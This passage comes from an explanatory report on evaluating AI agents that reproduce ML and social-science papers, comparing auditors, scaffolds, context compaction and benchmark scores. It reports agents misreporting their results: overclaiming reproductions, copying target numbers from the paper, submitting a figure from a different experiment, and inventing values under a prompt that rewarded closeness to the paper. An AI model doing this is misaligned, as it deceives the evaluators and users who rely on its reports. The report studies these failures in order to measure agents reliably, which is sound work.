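One of these tasks concerns an eight-element smartphone antenna system. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both got the radio simulator to run and reproduced several secondary properties, including some of the separation between the antennas' signals. Neither reproduced the main result, the low power the antennas reflect at the intended frequencies. GPT-6 Astra entered a critical length as a reference value but never used it in the antenna model. It scored 43.5%, and Opus 5 scored 41.3%.

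A partial score of this kind is useful for tracking progress because it shows that an agent can build and run a complicated simulation. It is much less useful for judging whether the antenna works as the paper claims. The full rate is better for that, although the 0.9 threshold is itself a choice, and an agent could in principle pass it while missing one lightly weighted part of the claim.

### RECLAIM's audit

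Salunkhe and colleagues give each run's files and transcript to an auditor, a language model that checks how the agent obtained its result, rather than rerunning the agent's work. They use Claude Sonnet 5 for every run.

The auditor traces each reported number to the command that produced it and checks that the agent ran the right experiment, on the right data and at the right scale. If the records leave doubt, the auditor can write its own scoring program and recalculate the number from saved outputs, such as an accuracy from a file of predictions. It would not retrain the model.

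The auditor gives the run a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. If the target is a single number and the paper states no tolerance, the result must be within 5% of the target. For the image-recognition paper with a target of 79.42%, the accuracy would have to be between about 75.4% and 83.4%. A serious breach, such as copying the number from the paper or substituting a different measurement, reduces the score to zero. The auditor gave 55 runs a zero for such breaches.

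An audit takes much less compute than a rerun when the experiments are large. RECLAIM's agents used 1,888 H100-hours, and rerunning their final experiments could have added substantially to that. An audit is also well suited to catching misattributed numbers, because the auditor has the record of how each number was produced. Its main weakness is that it cannot establish whether the code would work on a fresh machine. An auditor could credit an agent with a reproduction that depended on an unrecorded change to its environment.

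To test the auditor, Salunkhe and colleagues had three people grade the 396 runs that started. One person graded each run, without seeing the auditor's verdict. Measured against these grades, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 for deciding whether a run was a reproduction. The PaperBench judge had a similar F1 of 0.83, but it grades single requirements, while the auditor grades whole runs. The human graders also worked from the same files as the auditor, so their agreement with it does not rule out that an agent had edited its logs.

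At the end of each run, the agent also had to state whether it had reproduced the result. Agents claimed 128 reproductions, while the auditor confirmed 73 across all runs. The disagreement went in both directions:

| Agent | Reproductions claimed | Reproductions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| The other two agents together | 66 | 36 |
| All four agents | 128 | 73 |

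At least eight of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 27 confirmed reproductions came from runs in which it had not claimed success, so at most 65 of the 128 claims were correct by the auditor's standard.

Salunkhe and colleagues do not explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few reproductions. It may have counted small differences from the paper as failures even when they were within the tolerance. Some of the unclaimed reproductions may also come from runs whose final report was unreadable, since only 359 of the 400 runs had a usable self-assessment.

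The auditor makes mistakes too, but with an F1 of 0.82, its mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap as large as MiniMax-M2.7's. The agents also exaggerated by different proportions, so ranking them by their claims gives the wrong order. Such a ranking would put MiniMax-M2.7 well ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the auditor confirmed almost three times as many reproductions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

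## The scaffold that connects the model to its tools

The scaffold affects an agent's score because the agent can only do what the scaffold allows. Most scaffolds are built around a short loop and differ mainly in their prompts, their tools and what they do when the record of a run gets too long.

### The tool loop

The loop below is based on a minimal example in *Custom Agents*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the evaluation library of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It adds an end_task tool and run limits to that example.

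```
history = [system prompt, task instructions]
repeat:
    input = fit_to_window(history)
    reply = query_model(input, tool_descriptions)
    add reply to history
    call = parse_tool_call(reply)
    if there is no call:
        add "please continue" to history
    else if call is end_task:
        stop
    else:
        result = run_in_sandbox(call)
        add result to history
    if the run has reached a limit:
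        stop
```

The system prompt contains general rules for the agent, and the task instructions describe the particular job. Before each query, the scaffold combines these with the history of the run into a single input. It has to include the history every time because the model has no memory of earlier queries.

The scaffold also sends the model each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model replies with ordinary text and a tool call in a fixed format. It might call the shell with the command nvidia-smi, which lists the machine's GPUs. The scaffold then extracts the tool's name and arguments from the call and checks that they are valid. If they aren't, it can return an error message so that the model can try again. A model that often gets the format wrong will waste much of its run. Starace and colleagues found that o3-mini frequently struggled to use its tools.

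Next, the scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the history. A training program can print thousands of lines, so Inspect shortens any result that exceeds a set length. Finally, the scaffold checks the run limits and starts again.

Long runs become expensive because the model rereads the history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the input reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, and by then the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

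Most of these loops follow ReAct, a pattern that Yao and colleagues described in a 2023 paper of the same name. The model writes out its reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and reasons again. Suppose a training program stops with an out-of-memory error. The model might write that a batch of 64 images is too large for the GPU, reduce the batch to 16 and run the program again. If the error comes back, the model has evidence that its explanation was wrong or incomplete, which it would not get if it wrote the whole program in one reply.

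UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* recommends the ReAct pattern as the baseline for judging more complex agents, because it can be surprisingly hard to design an agent that does better across varied tasks. Newer models already reason at length before each reply, so they probably need less prompting to reason, but they still need to see the results of their actions.

### PaperBench's BasicAgent

Starace and colleagues built BasicAgent, their main scaffold, from an older standard agent in Inspect. They tried it on a few of the papers and revised the system prompt when they saw what went wrong. They list four faults from these trials. They renamed the submission tool to discourage models from calling it too soon, and the wording of the prompt suggests how they dealt with the other three:

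| Fault in the trials | Prompt line or tool that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The model described a plan for replicating the paper and called no tools | An instruction to use the shell and Python tools and do the replication itself |
| The model, especially a reasoning model such as o1, tried to finish in one reply by submitting a huge message with several pieces of code | An instruction to work "bit by bit", with one tool call per message |
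| The model did not read the whole paper | A file reader with pages and keyword search, and a reminder to call it several times |
| The model ended the run very quickly | A renamed submission tool and an instruction to keep working until time runs out |

The paged reader prevents a long paper from filling the model's input all at once. But it makes it easy for the model to stop after the first page, which is presumably why the prompt includes the reminder.

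Allowing only one tool call per message makes the model read each result before it acts again, but it also requires more queries. To read five short files, an agent has to send five messages, and it rereads the whole history each time.

Much of the prompt is in capital letters, including an order to "ACTUALLY REPLICATE the paper YOURSELF". Starace and colleagues wrote these lines to correct the habits of models from early 2025 or before, and a newer model may not need them. The reversal between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the second scaffold suggests that a prompt can also suit some models better than others.

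### Inspect's standard agent

Inspect's current standard agent, react(), runs until the model calls a tool named submit(). Some other scaffolds end the run as soon as a reply contains no tool call. This can end a run by accident, because a model sometimes writes that it is about to call a tool and then fails to do so. In that case, react() sends a message asking the model to take the next step, or to call submit() if it has finished.

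The submit() tool can also allow several attempts, though the default is one. The scaffold grades each answer and, if it is wrong, sends the model feedback saying so and lets it continue. Several attempts would be hard to combine with PaperBench's grading, because each one would need a clean rerun and a full set of judgements, and the feedback would reveal information about the hidden rubric.

By default, react() stops the run when the history no longer fits in the model's input. That is harmless in short tasks, but an evaluator who forgets to change the setting for a 12-hour reproduction could grade unfinished work.

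### Keeping a long run within the context window

A model's context window is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take in at once. Over several hours, error messages, training logs and pages of the paper can easily exceed it. BasicAgent deals with this by removing old messages as the window fills up, except for the instructions. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes this method and several others, which by default start when the input reaches 90% of the window:

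| Method | What the scaffold does | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Deletes the oldest messages and keeps 80% of the conversation | Early facts, such as a setting from the paper's appendix |
| Editing | Deletes old reasoning, then the results of all but the last three tool calls | The reasons for earlier decisions and the output of earlier experiments |
| Summarising | Replaces the history with a model's summary of the task, progress, discoveries and next steps | Any detail that the summary leaves out or gets wrong |
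| Native compaction | Has the model's provider compress the history into the provider's own format | Details that an evaluator may be unable to identify |
| Notes | Warns the agent to save important information to files before one of the other methods runs | Anything the agent did not write down |

The agent can recover some of what it loses, since the paper, the code and any saved logs are still in the sandbox, but only if it detects that something is missing. If the only record that a library version crashed was in a deleted message, the agent may well try that version again.

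A summary can also cause problems when it comes right after a failed tool call. mabl's *Why I'm gating compaction on the last tool call* (2026) describes an agent whose click on a page failed. The scaffold summarised the history before the agent's next move and left out the failed click. The agent then switched to a completely different strategy. The proposed fix is to block summaries immediately after a failed tool call. This is an anecdote from one session, but a reproduction agent could run into the same problem after a failed training run.

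UK AISI recommends an automatic setting that uses the provider's native compaction where available and summaries elsewhere. Its guide includes no measurements of how much either method affects an agent's work. Native compaction only works with some OpenAI and Anthropic models, so this setting could shorten the histories of GPT and DeepSeek models in different ways, which makes it harder to compare models from different companies.

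Software faults can have a similar effect. Inspect counted some of the reasoning from OpenAI's reasoning models twice, which made compaction start too early. UK AISI fixed this fault in October, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In earlier tests with compaction, these models may have lost old material sooner than they should have.

All these methods change only the model's input. Inspect keeps the full history, so an auditor can still trace a number back to a command that is no longer in that input.

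### Claude Code, Codex and Harbor

Many evaluations in 2026 use scaffolds that companies built for programmers, such as Claude Code and Codex. Both run in a terminal, where they can read and edit files and run commands. Claude Code can also search the web and connect to outside services. Evaluators have to configure these scaffolds to run without asking a person for permission, as Codex does in its automatic mode.

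These products also have ways of organising long tasks. Inspect includes an agent called deepagent(), which, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, combines patterns that Claude Code and Codex made popular. It has a to-do list, a memory for notes, and subagents, which are separate loops that the main agent can delegate work to. By default, a subagent starts with an empty history and returns only a summary. For example, a subagent could search 30 files for the place where a program loads its data and report a single line number. This saves a lot of space in the main agent's context window, but the main agent can't see how the subagent reached its answer.

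Testing a model in one of these products gives a better idea of what people can do with it in practice, but the company can change the product at any time. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the versions tested: 2.0.22 of Claude Code and 0.47.0 of Codex. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a later difference in results came from the model or from an update to the scaffold.

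Scaffolds are easier to compare if the task doesn't depend on any of them. Harbor, a framework from the makers of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, is designed for this. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container and a test script. For a reproduction task, the instruction could name the result to obtain, the container could hold the paper and the test script could check the agent's output. An evaluator can run the same task with Claude Code, Codex or another scaffold by changing one option in a command.

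Harbor installs most scaffolds inside the container, which lets them use their own tools. Others run outside and send commands in. A scaffold inside the container shares a machine with the agent's experiments, so an experiment that uses up the memory could also crash the scaffold.

Harbor's own reference scaffold, Terminus-2, runs outside the sandbox. It gives the model a single tool, a terminal session, where the model can type, scroll through output, use menus and open more shells as a person would. By default, Terminus-2 summarises the history when fewer than 8,000 tokens of the context window are free.

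Runs that share a task format can still differ in other conditions. If the evaluator doesn't specify how much a model should reason, Harbor uses each scaffold's default, so the same model could reason more in one scaffold than in another. Harbor can run the test script outside the agent's environment, which keeps the agent from tampering with the checks. This doesn't guarantee a clean rerun, because the script may only inspect files that the agent saved.

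### DeepCode's staged pipeline

In BasicAgent, the model decides when to read, write and test. Li and colleagues instead built DeepCode as a pipeline with three fixed stages, each with its own agents. They wanted to give the model only the information it needs at each point, because the paper and the growing codebase would otherwise have to share the limited space in the context window.

The planning stage first splits the paper at its section headings, so that an agent can fetch a single section, such as the one on model architecture. One agent identifies the paper's main contributions and experiments. Another extracts the equations, pseudocode, network layers and training settings. A third combines their work into a blueprint that specifies the files to write, what each component should do, the software required and how to check the results.

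In the coding stage, DeepCode writes one file at a time:

```
while files remain to be written:
    context = blueprint + summaries of the relevant finished files
    code = query_model(context)
    add a summary of code to the memory
    clear the context
    choose the next file
```

Each summary records the file's purpose, its dependencies, and the functions and classes that other files can use. When DeepCode writes a training script, for instance, its input shows how to call the model it has already written, but leaves out the several hundred lines of code that implement that model. The input therefore grows much more slowly than the codebase. DeepCode can also look up examples in an index of other repositories, such as those of papers that the target paper cites, but it is not allowed to use the target paper's original code.

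The last stage checks for missing files and poor code, then installs the software in a sandbox and runs the main programs on automatically generated test data. If a program fails, an agent edits the code and runs it again until the program works or the agent reaches a maximum number of tries.

This design addresses some of the faults that Starace and colleagues saw. The model can't stop after describing a plan, because the pipeline goes on to the coding stage. But the coding agents work from the blueprint instead of the paper, so if the planning stage copies a learning rate incorrectly, the error will probably remain in the final code. Running the code on test data is unlikely to reveal the error, since a program with the wrong learning rate still runs.

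Li and colleagues tested DeepCode only on PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades code without running it. DeepCode's score of 73.5% therefore doesn't measure how often its code would reproduce a paper's results.

### Faraday, a model trained to direct a coding agent

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that systems with hand-designed roles for several agents are brittle and restrict what the agents can explore. They kept the scaffold simple and trained the model instead. Their agent, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It can hand programming to Codex running GPT-5.5, a model probably more than 100 times larger.

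Faraday has five tools, modelled on those in Codex, for editing files, reading files, listing folders, searching text and running shell commands. Unlike BasicAgent, Faraday can make several calls in one reply, and the scaffold runs them at the same time. Faraday can also leave an experiment running in the background while it does something else.

To use Codex, Faraday runs a script from the shell with a request and a deadline. The script returns a record of the commands Codex ran, their output and how long each step took. If Codex misses the deadline, Faraday gets a partial record. The next request normally continues the same Codex session, but Faraday can start a new one or run several at once.

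In each training task, Faraday has to reproduce one figure from a machine learning paper. It sees the paper with the figure blacked out and has 60 minutes and one seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU. In most cases it has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim. Falck and colleagues used 242 such tasks, and Faraday made eight attempts at a task each time it came up. A judge scored every attempt three times, and the training made Faraday more likely to repeat the choices from the higher-scoring attempts.

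The judge also estimated how much each turn, meaning one reply from Faraday, had contributed to the outcome. If turn k contains nₖ tokens and has weight uₖ, the weights satisfy:

u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … = n₁ + n₂ + …

Suppose an attempt has one turn of 100 tokens and another of 300. Weights of 2.5 and 0.5 give 250 + 150 = 400, the same total as weighting every token at 1. Each token in the short turn then has five times as much influence as a token in the long one, while the size of the training update stays the same. This is useful when a brief decision, such as abandoning a bad experiment, matters more than a long stretch of routine work.

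One task shows what an outer model can add. The paper was about training neural networks to produce precisely timed signals. When the training failed at first, Codex tried to set up the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. Falck and colleagues chose their examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest lead, so this behaviour is not typical. The outer model also needs its own training to be useful. The original Qwen model, with the same scaffold and access to Codex, did worse than every other agent in the comparison, including Codex on its own.

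Faraday's scaffold does not shorten the history. If the history outgrows the context window, the run ends and the judge grades whatever the agent has produced. Falck and colleagues found that a window of 128,000 tokens was enough for one-hour tasks, but a 12-hour PaperBench run would be much more likely to exceed it. Unlike react(), the scaffold also ends the run when Faraday replies without a tool call. Training may have made accidental endings rare, since an attempt that stopped too soon would usually have scored badly.

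Faraday's model is also harder to separate from its scaffold, because one of its tools, Codex, is itself an agent with its own model, prompts and loop. Falck and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini inside Codex for most of the training, and found that switching to GPT-5.5 for the evaluation raised Faraday's scores. A score for Faraday therefore means little without the name and version of the coding agent it used.

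## How much the choice of scaffold changes the score

In December 2025, the CORE-Bench team declared the benchmark solved after the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% within about a week. Most of the rise came from running the model in a different scaffold, and the rest came from correcting grading mistakes.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

At its hardest level, CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code and data, but no instructions for running the code beyond a README file. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The CORE-Bench team also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares many models on the same benchmarks. The team built CORE-Agent, a scaffold for CORE-Bench, with Hugging Face's smolagents library so that they could swap models and keep everything else the same.

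The post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks (42%) with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The same model scored 78% with a scaffold built on Claude Code, which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini supplied.

Carlini had also found faults in the grading. The researchers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range was a single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some questions also had more than one valid interpretation. After checking by hand, the researchers accepted answers to eight tasks that the grader had marked wrong, and they dropped a task whose dataset was no longer online. This brought the score to 95%.

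The scaffold therefore seems to account for 36 points of the rise and the regrading for about 18. But the leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for the Claude Code run, and the grader may have rejected some of CORE-Agent's correct answers too. If it wrongly rejected CORE-Agent's answers on the same eight tasks, CORE-Agent's true score would be 27 out of 44, or 61%, which is still about 34 points below Claude Code's.

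The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has results for three other Claude models in both scaffolds. The CORE-Agent figures are each model's best result there, and the costs leave out any savings from caching:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points | Cost in CORE-Agent | Cost in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 | $153 | $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 | $92 | $68 |
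| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 | $100 | $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 | $412 | $332 |

Opus 4.1 scores highest of the four models in CORE-Agent and lowest in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run of the benchmark, and Opus 4.1's scores in the two scaffolds differ by only four tasks, so that difference could be chance. Opus 4.5's scores differ by 16 tasks, which is much too large a difference to be chance.

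CORE-Agent was a reasonable scaffold for earlier models. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that it consistently did better than a general-purpose scaffold on the leaderboard that was not designed for CORE-Bench.

The researchers were unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much from the switch. They suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, were hindering stronger ones. If either explanation is right, the next Claude model should also do badly in CORE-Agent.

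### The same models in three scaffolds

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected CORE-Bench and tested three models, each in three scaffolds. They had found errors in 15 of the original tasks, and in 20 tasks an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a stored results file. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new.

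| Model | CORE-Agent | The maker's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |

OpenCode is an open-source coding scaffold that works with models from many companies. The reasoning settings differ across the table. GPT-5.4 used more reasoning in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, and the Claude models ran in CORE-Agent with extended reasoning turned off.

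For GPT-5.4, Codex beat CORE-Agent by 44 points, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. Opus 4.6 solved every task when run in CORE-Agent, three more than in Claude Code. That difference may be due to chance, but a perfect score is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models, or recent Claude models, cannot work well in CORE-Agent. The gap for Opus 4.5 shrank from 36 points to eight, but this change is hard to interpret because 16 of the original 45 tasks are gone and Nadgir and colleagues edited others.

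The logs show that runs tended to fail for different reasons in the two scaffolds. The three models failed 26 times in CORE-Agent, and 19 of those failures were GPT-5.4's. In 14 of the 26, the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity. Most of the 20 failures in OpenCode happened because the run timed out, software would not install, or the agent gave up without an answer.

CORE-Agent also changed how the models looked for answers. GPT-5.4 used a vision model to read values off plotted figures 56% of the time in CORE-Agent, but almost never in Codex. When the paper's code had run cleanly, 93% of the answers read from figures were correct, compared with only about half when the agent had abandoned the original code.

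In one task, success depended on the combination of model and scaffold. The agent had to reproduce a classifier's score, but in CORE-Agent the links to the data pointed to the wrong place. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in CORE-Agent, but with a little extra work it replaced them and got the right answer. In Codex, GPT-5.4 could run the program. It traced a crash to a file path that was too long, changed one setting and solved the task.

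Nadgir and colleagues also compared ways of dealing with broken code. Agents that found the cause and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, so harder tasks alone do not explain it. It may partly arise because an agent is more likely to start again after a simple repair has failed. Agents in Codex made direct fixes in 82% of cases, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

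A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, so some of that difference is probably due to chance.

Some changes to a scaffold make little difference to the score. Nadgir and colleagues varied the number of subagents that GPT-5.4 could run at once in Codex from one to nine. Scores ranged from 92.3% to 97.4%, a difference of two tasks, and did not rise steadily with the number of subagents.

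### The effect of the prompt

The prompt is the easiest part of a scaffold to change, and the study of 54 social-science papers shows that it can greatly affect the score. Alizadeh and colleagues first wrote a prompt for Claude Code. With that prompt, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, while Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex answered 47.2% correctly.

They then wrote a longer prompt for Codex, which raised its accuracy to 62.1%. The original prompt discouraged changes to the authors' code. The new one required Codex to write a fresh script that ran the whole analysis, create any missing folders, replace file paths that worked only on the authors' computers, and translate Stata programs into R. If the script failed, Codex had to revise it and try again.

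The new prompt raised Codex's score by 15 points, but Codex was still 31 points behind Claude Code with Opus 4.6. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4% and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 92.3%, so the 31-point gap doesn't show that Claude Code is much better at rerunning research code in general. The two studies used different papers, prompts and network restrictions. Codex also had particular trouble with Stata in the social-science study, where it failed to produce an answer for 39% of the Stata questions.

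Results from a third prompt suggest that Codex had been giving up on questions it could answer. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the published papers, asked them to try other defensible approaches, and told them to choose the results closest to those in the paper. Codex's accuracy rose to 74.1%, from 65.4% with the papers and the normal prompt. The share of questions it left unanswered fell from 12.2% to 0.5%.

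This prompt would be bad for a real reproducibility check. On the ten questions with missing data, Codex's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% as it supplied numbers it could not have calculated. Its overall score was higher with this prompt, so an evaluator who looked only at that score would have preferred it, even though it made Codex less trustworthy.

### Scaffolds for rebuilding a method

The effect of the scaffold looks much smaller in *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents can write faithful code from a paper alone. It broke 30 machine learning papers from 2025 into 1,491 specific claims about the implementation, such as the value of a setting, the form of an equation or the order of two training stages. A judge, GPT-5.5, read the agent's code without running it and scored each claim from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 1 (faithful). A paper's score is the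 mean over its claims.

The comparison covered three scaffolds. BasicAgent is a plain tool loop modelled on PaperBench's. PaperCoder is a pipeline that plans, analyses the paper and then writes the code. OpenHands is a general software engineering scaffold in which the agent writes code, runs it and fixes the errors.

| Model | BasicAgent | PaperCoder | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.272 | 0.301 | 0.277 |
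| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.082 |

The choice of model changed the score about three times as much as the choice of scaffold. The models' averages across scaffolds ranged from 0.120 to 0.283, and the scaffolds' averages across models ranged from 0.193 to 0.249. The mean over all 12 combinations of model and scaffold was 0.221, and the best combination scored 0.301.

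The two stronger models gained almost nothing from OpenHands, and PaperCoder slightly lowered DeepSeek's score. The weaker models gained much more, perhaps partly because PaperCoder made them do more work. On one paper about fine-tuning image generators, GPT-4o finished in about three minutes and wrote four Python files in BasicAgent, compared with 29 minutes and eight files in PaperCoder.

Hu and colleagues argue that coding scaffolds help so little because they are designed to get programs running, and a program can run while implementing the wrong method. For a paper on segmenting objects in video, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands had to build an image encoder whose stages work at different resolutions. It used a standard encoder instead, a mistake that running the code would not reveal.

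Scaffolds can matter more for rerunning released code than for rebuilding a method, probably mainly because many of the problems in rerunning code produce an error message. The released code already contains the right method, so a scaffold that helps the agent find a missing package or a broken path can turn a failed task into a complete success. An agent that rebuilds a method has to compare its code with the paper, and error messages are of little use for that. Partial credit also makes the scaffold's effect look smaller on rebuilding tasks, since fixing one mistake changes only a small part of the score.

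The contrast is less clear than it looks from the numbers. Hu and colleagues did not run the code, so OpenHands got no direct credit for what it does best. They also limited each paper to 45 minutes and blocked web access. Some of the large effect on CORE-Bench came from faults in CORE-Agent, so it is as much evidence of a poor match between one model and one scaffold as of the benefits of a good scaffold.

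### DeepCode and Faraday

DeepCode's results are the best evidence that a scaffold can matter a lot for rebuilding too. Li and colleagues compared DeepCode with two commercial products, Claude Code and the AI code editor Cursor, on five papers from PaperBench Code-Dev. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepCode averaged 85%, Claude Code 59% and Cursor 58%. Codex, which used a different model, GPT-5-Codex, scored 40%.

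DeepCode led Claude Code by 47 points on a paper about approximating probability distributions, but by only seven on a paper about the inner workings of language models. Five papers are a small sample, and Li and colleagues designed DeepCode for this kind of task, while the commercial products have to handle all kinds of programming.

On all 20 papers, DeepCode scored 73.5%. PaperCoder scored 51.1%, o1 in PaperBench's second scaffold scored 43.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BasicAgent scored 35.4%. Much of DeepCode's lead over the o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs must come from its newer model. On three papers, DeepCode scored between 48% and 57% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 72% and 82% with Sonnet 4.5.

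Li and colleagues also compare DeepCode with machine learning PhD students and graduates. On three papers, DeepCode averaged 75.9%, slightly above the 72.4% for the best of three human attempts. But the people were attempting the full benchmark, so they also had to spend time running experiments, while DeepCode had to produce only the code.

DeepCode's most important component seems to be its memory of file summaries. Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that deleted old messages when the context window filled up. On three of five papers, this version scored between 33% and 43%, compared with 70% to 92% for the full system. On the other two, the memory raised the score by about ten points. Looking up examples in other repositories greatly improved the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash but did almost nothing for Sonnet 4.5.

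These findings are hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' finding that PaperCoder, another pipeline that plans before it codes, improved Claude's score by only 0.029. DeepCode's memory may be better, or the 45-minute limit may have lowered PaperCoder's score. The scoring also differs, because the PaperBench judge passes or fails each requirement, while Hu and colleagues' judge checks exact details and gives partial marks. Testing both pipelines with the same model and judge would help explain the difference.

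Faraday's results show the effect of training the model instead of redesigning the scaffold. Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with models running in their own developers' scaffolds. On 68 held-out tasks about applying AI to other sciences, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's in Claude Code and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's in Codex.

Falck and colleagues had Opus 4.8 rewrite the Codex prompt 24 times, each time using feedback from earlier attempts, but the final version did hardly any better than the original and did not close the gap.

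Faraday had an advantage over the others because its training rewarded it for doing well with the same kind of judge that graded the final test. People preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had picked cases where the judge already put Faraday well ahead. Still, the same model came last before this training, so training a model inside a scaffold can greatly improve how well it uses that scaffold.

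### Recent PaperBench scores

Current models are difficult to rank on Starace and colleagues' PaperBench because recent scores come from such different set-ups. The website LLM Stats lists one result, 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. That is three times the top score of 21.0% in the main experiment in 2025, but the comparison means little unless we know which scaffold and judge were used for the new score and whether the evaluators reran the code. DeepCode's 73.5% is higher, but it comes from the easier Code-Dev variant.

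*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) used one scaffold, OpenCode, to run PaperBench on four newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model replied without a tool call, the scaffold sent it a message saying that it had plenty of time left and asking it to take the next step.

The study used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, which was much less accurate than the standard judge, o3-mini, in PaperBench's tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original scores. Any table of PaperBench scores needs to list the judge as well as the scaffold.

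### One scaffold for all, or a different one for each model

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold a fair comparison should use. RECLAIM runs every model in one plain scaffold, while *PaperBenchX* uses Codex or Claude Code, depending on the model. An evaluator could also try several scaffolds and report each model's best score. The results from CORE-Bench v1.1 show how much this choice can matter:

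| Rule | Highest score | Next | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model in CORE-Agent | Opus 4.6 (100%) | Opus 4.5 (82.1%) | GPT-5.4 (51.3%) |
| Every model in OpenCode | GPT-5.4 (84.6%) | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (82.1%) | – |
| Each model in its maker's scaffold | GPT-5.4 (94.9%) | Opus 4.6 (92.3%) | Opus 4.5 (89.7%) |
| Best score in any scaffold | Opus 4.6 (100%) | GPT-5.4 (97.4%) | Opus 4.5 (89.7%) |

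Many of these differences are only one or two tasks, so the exact order is not reliable, except for GPT-5.4's last place in CORE-Agent. From that row alone, a reader would conclude that GPT-5.4 was far worse than Opus 4.6 at rerunning research code, but the other rows don't support that.

Testing every model with the same scaffold removes one difference between them. The scores then show how well each model works with a particular set of tools and prompts, which is useful to developers who want to change the model in an existing product. But a common scaffold favours models that suit its tools. The CORE-Bench researchers say they had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, and that Opus 4.5's result made them doubt this.

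A common scaffold is easier to defend for RECLAIM because it did not test Claude or GPT models, whose makers have their own widely used coding scaffolds. There was therefore less risk of testing a model without the tools it works best with. Even with a common scaffold, other settings can differ between models. In the October study of PaperBench, Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning setting and both GPT models ran at medium.

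Testing a model in its maker's scaffold measures something closer to what a customer gets, but it favours companies that can afford to build a good scaffold and train their models to use it. Other models have to be run in another company's scaffold, as GLM-5.2 was when Falck and colleagues ran it in Claude Code. If a company's score goes up, outsiders cannot tell whether the model or the scaffold improved. The results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent also suggest that the maker's scaffold is not always the best choice.

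Reporting a model's best score from any scaffold comes closest to measuring what the model can do, so it is best suited to safety decisions, where the main danger is underestimating a model. However, it favours the models that get the most attention, because each additional scaffold tried is another chance to find one that works well with the model.

Reporting a model's best score across several scaffolds also tends to overstate its success rate, because the best score is partly luck. If a model has a true success rate of 90% in each of three scaffolds, and an evaluator runs 39 tasks once in each, the standard error of each score is at most √(0.9 × 0.1 / 39), or about 4.8 points. The highest of the three scores will exceed the true rate by about 0.85 standard errors on average, which is up to about four points. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of papers and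 reporting the score on another.

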